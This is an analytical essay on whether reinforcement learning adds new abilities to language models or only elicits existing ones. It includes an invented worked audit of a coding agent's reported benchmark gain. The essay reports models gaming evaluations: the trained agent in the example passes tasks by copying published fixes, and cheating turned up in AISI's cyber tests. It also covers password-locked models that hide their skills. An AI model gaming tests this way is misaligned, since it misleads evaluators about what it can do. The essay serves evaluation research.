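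It is less clear that the model learned to combine functions for the first time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been trained on a lot of code and could probably trace nested functions before the experiment. The first stage then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 answers to problems with only one function. Afterwards, its most common mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the combination entirely, for instance by working through just one function. Reinforcement learning removed that mistake, and most of the remaining failures were errors within a single function. Reinforcement learning may therefore have undone a tendency that the fine-tuning created, much as it restored hidden skills in Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with their definitions provided would help settle this.

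### When reinforcement learning fails to combine skills

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan's. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values, and each calculation uses the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations substantially improved a model that had already seen worked examples with two. It did not improve a model that had seen only single calculations, even though that model could do each calculation separately.

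The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of this conflict. Yuan's model was trained on problems that paired two functions, which it could already solve on some attempts. A model that has never chained two calculations may never complete a chain of three, and then it has no successes to learn from.

Practising skills separately is seldom enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 percent on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps much less with combined tasks. Models still need the separate skills, however. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a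 small Llama model that learned the skills separately and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning scored 36.9 percent on a zero-shot test, compared with 10.5 percent after fine-tuning directly on solutions to the combined tasks.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to more ordinary prompts by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4 percent on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3 percent when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4 and 58.5 percent. Since the models trained without pairs already solved 40 percent or more of the chains, these gains are better evidence of improved reliability than of a new ability.

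An overall score can also hide combinations that a model still can't manage. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) sorted Countdown solutions by the shape of the expression. Models learned balanced shapes such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before lopsided ones. They handled problems with more numbers than those in training, and even new shapes, but stayed weak on expressions that nest to the right, such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

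### Shortcuts that the model builds for itself

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a new procedure in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. Because they knew the rules and the pretraining data, they could check every replacement the model made.

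The model first became more reliable at single replacements. It then began to merge them into valid larger steps. Some combined several successive replacements, and others made independent replacements at the same time. The model reused these steps on other problems and solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

A plausible explanation is that the model sometimes skips a step by accident. If the skip is valid, the answer is right and the reward makes such skips more common. The model can then skip more steps. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers worked at first and then levelled off. It produced many invalid shortcuts, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated on valid ones. This may also help explain why fine-tuning did badly in Yuan's experiment, since it trains the model only on successful responses and doesn't make failed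 ones less likely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, on logic circuit simplification problems. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could reach valid compressed solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. A strict definition of acquisition might exclude these solutions because the starting version did occasionally produce them. But the larger steps in these solutions also worked on a type of problem that training had never required, which is hard to explain as a stored solution becoming more likely.

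### Why zero success stops learning

All these methods need occasional successes, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. For a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ rollouts, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 0.001, the chance that a group contains at least one success is about 1.6 percent, so roughly one group in 63 provides a training signal for that problem. In a group with exactly one success, the success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If the success rate is zero, no group contains a success, however long training runs.

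The model can still improve indirectly on a problem the base model cannot solve, because it uses the same parameters for all problems. Zhang's models learned to solve problems with 15 to 20 operations by training on shorter ones. When no suitable easier problems exist, researchers have to change the reward or show the model part of a solution.

### Partial credit and a sudden jump

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial credit with a benchmark called DELTA. Some of its tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the player builds a factory that reads colours from the front of the strip, adds colours to the back and decides whether to accept the robot. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solutions in that language existed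 for a model to memorise.

In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, did not improve it. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, when fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passed every test.

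That gave the model enough of a start to learn when training went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. Its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. The trained model solved all the test puzzles.

The long wait is expected when successes are so rare. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, a fully correct program appears about once every 13 steps. But the puzzles in this family can probably be solved in much the same way, so a success on one can raise the chance of success on the others, and progress speeds up.

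This is strong evidence that the model acquired a new capability, under a definition based on 128 attempts. Nobody showed it a solution, and the partial rewards reflected only how many tests it had passed. The new capability may be fairly narrow, though. The model may already have known how to search for a pattern in an ordinary programming language and only lacked a way to do it in this one. Putting a worked example from the same family in the base model's prompt would test this. If it could then solve the other puzzles, it was missing much less than its score of zero suggested.

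Partial credit didn't always work. In a harder family called PREPEND, the partial reward rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were similar enough. Models that first learned to recognise other colour patterns went on to master the target family, but models that first practised reading colours as binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds of practice were about equally hard.

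Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. On several combinations it had not trained on, such as moving containers with gravity, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent. The rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of insight, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats perfectly.

### Hints from a teacher

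Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used worked solutions from a stronger model to overcome zero success rates. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and picked some problems that the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 teacher solutions to such problems, then ran GRPO on a wider selection of problems. They did this three times, choosing new problems each time, for five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

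The new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the five base models had left 538 problem cases unsolved after 256 attempts. The new method solved 226 of them, but the total fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 cases that their base models had solved.

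These counts overstate how far the problems were beyond the base model's ability. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Some of the base scores also look too low. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems and 15.2 percent of MATH-500 on one attempt. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7 percent on AIME 2024 for a small model distilled from an earlier version of R1. A short token limit or a missed answer format could explain the difference, and training might then have raised the scores by teaching the model to finish within the limit or use the right format. The paper's tables also give two different single-attempt scores for the trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, 63.9 percent and 46.1 percent, although the scores at 256 attempts match.

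Cai and colleagues' comparisons do not show whether the teacher or the reinforcement learning supplied the skill. They compare their method with the base models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with models that received only the teacher's solutions. Each model received between 60 and 103 of these solutions over the three rounds. That is too few to cover the variety of problems in the tests, but enough to teach the general habits the teacher had been told to follow, such as checking its work halfway through, trying another method and putting its answer in a box. The solutions could also have brought out an ability the models already had, as single demonstrations did in the password-locked models.

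To separate these effects, a team would need four versions of each model: one with no further training, one with teacher solutions only, one with reinforcement learning only, and one with both. If the solutions alone raised pass@256 by 8 points, most of the 9.8-point gain would come from the teacher. If they raised it by 1 point and reinforcement learning alone had no effect, the gain would depend on the combination, with the hints making success possible and the rewards making it more common. Until someone tests the missing version, the study is good evidence that the combined training works, but weak evidence about what reinforcement learning itself contributes.

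### Agents that look things up

An agent can use the result of one search to choose the next, and no number of separate guesses can replace this. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may have to look up the director first and then search for that person. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure PASS@($k,T$), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt is allowed at most $T$ searches. If extra searches help but extra attempts don't, the agent is gaining from the information it finds.

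They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on expert search records. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. When a search tool was available, the models could search up to five times per attempt.

| Kind of problem | Base model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Problems RL gained and lost |
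|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

The reinforcement-trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts on questions where the second search depends on the first. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, which most studies of mathematics without tools did not find.

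The numbers are small. Six coin tosses split five to one or more unevenly about 22 percent of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten problems gained and two lost, which would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. These lists also change without relevant training, since six mathematics problems were gained or lost although the 200 training questions included no mathematics. The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger. On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

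Their own analysis of the cause also points more towards elicitation than their headline claim does. They found that training made the agent favour its existing strategies that more often led to correct answers. Most of the improvement came from how it used the information it retrieved rather than what it searched for.

*KARL* reports a larger gain. The software company Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. The company trained it on two kinds of search task, and the model also improved on four others. The trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen.

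For someone paying for the searches, that is a big improvement, but it doesn't require a new ability. Suppose the base model has a 5 percent chance of success per attempt on every question. It then succeeds at least once in sixteen attempts 56 percent of the time. A trained model with a 34 percent chance per attempt does slightly better with two attempts. Both models could solve every question, but the trained one is more reliable. Comparing models over several hundred attempts instead of sixteen would better show which questions the base model could not answer at all.

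### Proofs of famous open problems

Recent results in mathematics seem to offer a simpler argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Developers train the models behind such results partly with reinforcement learning. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so the model can't have memorised a proof.

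The proof shows that the whole system can do something no earlier system could. But that system includes pretraining, reinforcement learning, software tools, a lot of computation while the model works, and people. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Automatic checking and repeated attempts can make up for much of a model's unreliability. Suppose a proof consists of 10,000 small steps, and a program can check each one. A model that gets a step right 1 percent of the time would almost certainly complete the proof if it had 2,000 attempts at each step. If reinforcement learning raised that rate to 50 percent, the model would still complete the proof, and the average number of attempts per step would fall from 100 to 2. In real research, though, someone has to work out what the steps should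 be, and reinforcement learning may help much more with that than with completing steps that are already known.

To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to run the same system with the model from before that training, using the same tools, computation and human help. If the earlier model could also find the proof, but only with fifty times the computation, reinforcement learning would have made the search more efficient. If it failed even with the most computation the developer could provide, the result would count as a new ability under the practical definitions researchers use.

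## A worked assessment of one reported gain

This example is invented because developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to run every check on a real result. A company trains a coding agent with reinforcement learning, then tests the base and trained models on the same 500 programming tasks, with one attempt per task. The base model passes 200 tasks and the trained model passes 310, so the company reports a rise from 40 to 62 percent. An evaluator has the transcripts of all 1,000 attempts and can query both models.

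### From 22 points to 5

| Step | Base model | Trained model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 200 of 500 | 310 of 500 | 22 |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 195 of 500 | 270 of 500 | 15 |
| Accept correct answers that the extractor missed | 215 of 500 | 275 of 500 | 12 |
| Keep only tasks newer than the training data | 120 of 300 | 147 of 300 | 9 |
| Give the base model a better prompt | 132 of 300 | 147 of 300 | 5 |

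The transcripts show that the trained model cheated on 40 of the tasks it passed, mostly by copying published fixes, while the base model cheated on 5. If the evaluator closes the shortcut and reruns those tasks, each honest solution by the trained model adds 0.2 points back to the gain.

The company's extractor reads code changes in only one layout. A more flexible extractor finds 20 more correct answers from the base model and 5 more from the trained model.

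The gain is 16.5 points on the 200 older tasks and 9 points on the 300 newer ones. Memorised fixes could explain the difference, or some of it could be chance, but the evaluator can use the newer tasks without settling this.

Last, the evaluator tries the same ten prompts on both models, uses separate tasks to pick the best prompt for each, and audits and rescores the new runs as before. The base model passes 12 more tasks with its new prompt, while the trained model does best with the prompt it already had.

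### Could the last five points be chance?

Of the 300 newer tasks, the trained model alone solves 33 and the base model alone solves 18. On the other 249 the two models have the same result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models through their differences on each question, which here gives

$$z \approx \frac{33-18}{\sqrt{33+18}} = \frac{15}{7.14} \approx 2.1$$

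The 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 0.4 to 9.6 points. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as independent, $z$ would have been only 1.2.

The result is still borderline. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version, McNemar's test with a continuity correction. With $b$ and $c$ as the numbers of tasks that only one model solves, it calculates

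$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{14^2}{51} \approx 3.84$$

which is almost exactly the usual 5 percent threshold. Both calculations also assume that the tasks are independent. If many of them come from the same few software projects, a model that understands one project may solve several of its tasks together. Allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test that Miller examined. In this case, an increase of a tenth would be enough for the interval to include zero.

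### Twelve tasks won and nine lost

The evaluator then gives each model 256 attempts at each of the 300 newer tasks. Twelve tasks are solved only by the trained model, and 9 only by the base model. If each of these 21 tasks were equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. The totals are therefore not evidence that the trained model can solve more tasks overall.

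Some of the 12 tasks might still reflect a new ability, depending on how often the trained model solves them. Luck could easily explain one success in 256 attempts, but not 150. Yang's stricter count therefore includes a problem only if the other model solves it in at least half of its attempts.

Zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2 percent. Giving each model another 2,048 attempts at each of the 21 tasks would take about 86,000 rollouts, and a base model that still never succeeded at a task would probably have a success rate below 0.15 percent on it. Someone should also search the base model's failed attempts for the step that makes the trained model's solution work. Yang had language models do this for 57 problems that a base model never got right, though the base model had run out of tokens on some attempts. They found the deciding step in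 its attempts at 56 of the 57 problems. If the same happens here, the base model was already producing the deciding step but failing to use it or follow through on it.

### What follows and what needs more evidence

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering of reinforcement learning, sets three conditions for a credible gain. The gain must reflect the intended ability, come from the change credited with it, and hold up when someone repeats the comparison. The evaluator's corrections mainly address the first condition.

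| Claim | Verdict | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent became 22 points better at programming | Not supported | Rerunning the cheated tasks would refine the estimate |
| It is more reliable on new tasks | Probably, by a few points | More tasks, from more projects |
| Correct rewards caused the improvement | Unknown | Several training runs with random and format rewards |
| The method would produce this gain again | Unknown | Several repeats of the original training |
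| The agent acquired a new ability | Not shown | More attempts at the 21 tasks, and a reading of the solutions |

The control runs would need a larger test as well. If random rewards produce 2 of the 5 points, the team would need about 1,500 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the remaining 3-point difference. This assumes that the two trained models disagree about as often as the pair above. With 300 tasks, the team could easily miss the difference.

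### Why the order changes each cause's share

With the corrections made in the order above, cheating accounts for 7 of the 22 points and the older tasks for 3. The shares would differ if the evaluator had removed the older tasks first. Suppose that 30 of the trained model's 40 cheated passes were on older tasks, because those had more published fixes to copy, as were 3 of the base model's 5. Before any other correction, the trained model then passes 154 of the newer tasks and the base model 110, a gain of 14.7 points. In this order, removing the older tasks accounts for 7.3 points and the audit for 2.7.

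| Cause | Points if the audit comes first | Points if the older tasks go first |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 7 | 2.7 |
| Missed answers | 3 | 3 |
| Older tasks | 3 | 7.3 |
| Base model's prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Remaining gain | 5 | 5 |

Either correction removes a pass obtained by cheating on an older task, so that removal counts toward whichever correction is applied first. The remaining gain is the same in both orders because both end with the same tasks, prompts and scoring.

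Yang's split between finishing and reliability has the same problem. If $f$ is the share of attempts that finish and $r$ the share of finished attempts that are right, the score is $fr$. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained one, the gain is

$$f_1r_1 - f_0r_0 = (f_1-f_0)\,r_1 + f_0\,(r_1-r_0)$$

The first term is the part of the gain due to finishing, and the second is the part due to reliability. This formula counts all of the overlap, $(f_1-f_0)(r_1-r_0)$, as finishing, although the overlap exists only because both shares changed. On one group of training problems, finishing made up 71 percent of the gain with this formula and 50 percent when Yang divided the overlap equally. An evaluator who wants to report each cause's contribution should calculate the split in several orders and give the range.

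### What each check costs

| Check, roughly from cheapest to most expensive | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Rescore the answers, separate tasks by date, compare the models task by task | Stored outputs, task dates |
| Audit transcripts and run stronger tests | Stored outputs, a judge model, some human reading |
| Try other prompts and token limits, test for memorised questions | Queries to both models |
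| Make 256 attempts at each of 300 tasks | About 154,000 rollouts |
| Steer the base model or examine its internal activity | Model weights |
| Compare the training reward with a trusted measure | The training rollouts and their rewards |
| Train with random or format rewards, repeat the original training | Base model weights, training code and data, several new runs |

Comparing the training rewards is expensive only for outsiders, because the company already has the rollouts. The company should make this comparison early, while it can still stop a bad run.

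It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, because the evaluator can stop if they remove the whole gain. The audit takes more work than rescoring but is worth doing early, since the later comparisons depend on knowing which passes are real. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that even a complete record of a verifier's decisions can't show this. The same verifier could accept the same answers in two worlds, one where all of them are correct and one where some are wrong. The training records would be identical, so a detector that used only those records would raise an alarm equally often in both.

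### What outsiders can learn from outputs alone

An outsider with only the 1,000 transcripts and the task dates can make the first three corrections and arrive at 9 points. That is 4 points too high, but the outsider can't discover this without trying other prompts on the base model. Outputs can show that the trained model cheated more often and that the published gain is too large, but not that the base model lacked an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum unless the model cooperates.

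*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers often limit outside evaluators to sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. This would be enough for the prompt tests and the 256 attempts if the developer also offers the base model. Access to the model's token probabilities would help measure rare successes. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), this access lets evaluators estimate performance more directly than sampling does.

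More queries can sometimes make up for missing access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated several kinds of audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* More data and computing power helped most when the auditor was estimating a model's bias between groups, while access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting falsified responses. No number of queries can replace a random-reward run, which an outsider can do only with the base model's weights and the training set-up. Without these, the outsider has to rely on the company to do the run.

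### What the company should publish

Gupta and Joshi's survey of verifier errors lists what training studies should report. The list includes the verifier's version and settings, a separate description of the evaluation grader, and the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. It also includes a trusted reward alongside the training reward, results for both the final and the best checkpoint, pass@k as well as pass@1, and the variation between seeds. To help readers interpret the gain, studies should include random- and format-reward baselines, a contamination test, benchmarks newer than the model, and results for each problem.

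With these items, a reader could calculate the uncorrected gain on the newer tasks and count how many of those tasks only one model passed. The list also requires more than one model family, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen. Because the list is about the verifier, it leaves out agent transcripts and the prompts tried on the base model. A reader needs both to calculate the 33-to-18 split. In the invented case, cheating and the base model's prompt account for 11 of the 22 points when the audit is done first, so the company should publish the transcripts and prompts too.

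### How the verdict matters to different users

A trained model can do the same harm whether training elicited a dangerous ability or added it, so the distinction matters little to a safety assessor judging that model. It matters when assessing the base model, because if the ability was already there, anyone who has that model may be able to bring it out with a better prompt or a little training.

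The assessor would also have to interpret the corrections differently if the 500 tasks were cyberattacks. The assessor would keep the older tasks, because a memorised attack could still do damage. Breaking into the grader might itself take the skill the assessor is worried about. Someone who can check results automatically could also use an attack that works once in 256 attempts.

Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, making a model look less skilled and therefore safer than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that limiting agents' compute has this effect. The Decoder reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The EU's code of practice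 for AI developers requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating models' capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends trying the test procedure on a model known to have the ability being tested. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the tests find nothing. If the procedure detects the ability in nine out of ten models that have it, and never reports it in models that don't, the chance falls to about 9 percent. If it detects the ability in only two out of ten, the chance is still about 44 percent.

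An assessor can sometimes reach a decision without a precise score. METR had no robust time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but judged from other evidence that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

A researcher comparing training methods needs the corrected gain and the control runs. Suppose a rival method has a reported gain of 12 points, and 8 of them remain after the same corrections. It looks better than the company's method, although the company's reported gain is 10 points larger. If random rewards produce most of a method's remaining gain, its reward design accounts for little of it. The researcher also has to choose the measure before seeing the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them to make a result look better.

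A forecaster who expects each round of training to add 22 points would predict 84 percent after the next round, while one who starts from the corrected score of 49 percent and adds 5 points would predict 54 percent. If training only elicits abilities the base model already has, the share of tasks the base model can solve in many attempts is also a rough ceiling on the score after further training of the same kind.

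The testing budget can change a forecast just as much. According to The Decoder's description of AISI's study, the time horizon on cyber tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days with the small token budget and every 40 to 50 days with the large one. Over a year, doubling every 80 days multiplies the horizon by about 24, and doubling every 45 days multiplies it by nearly 280.
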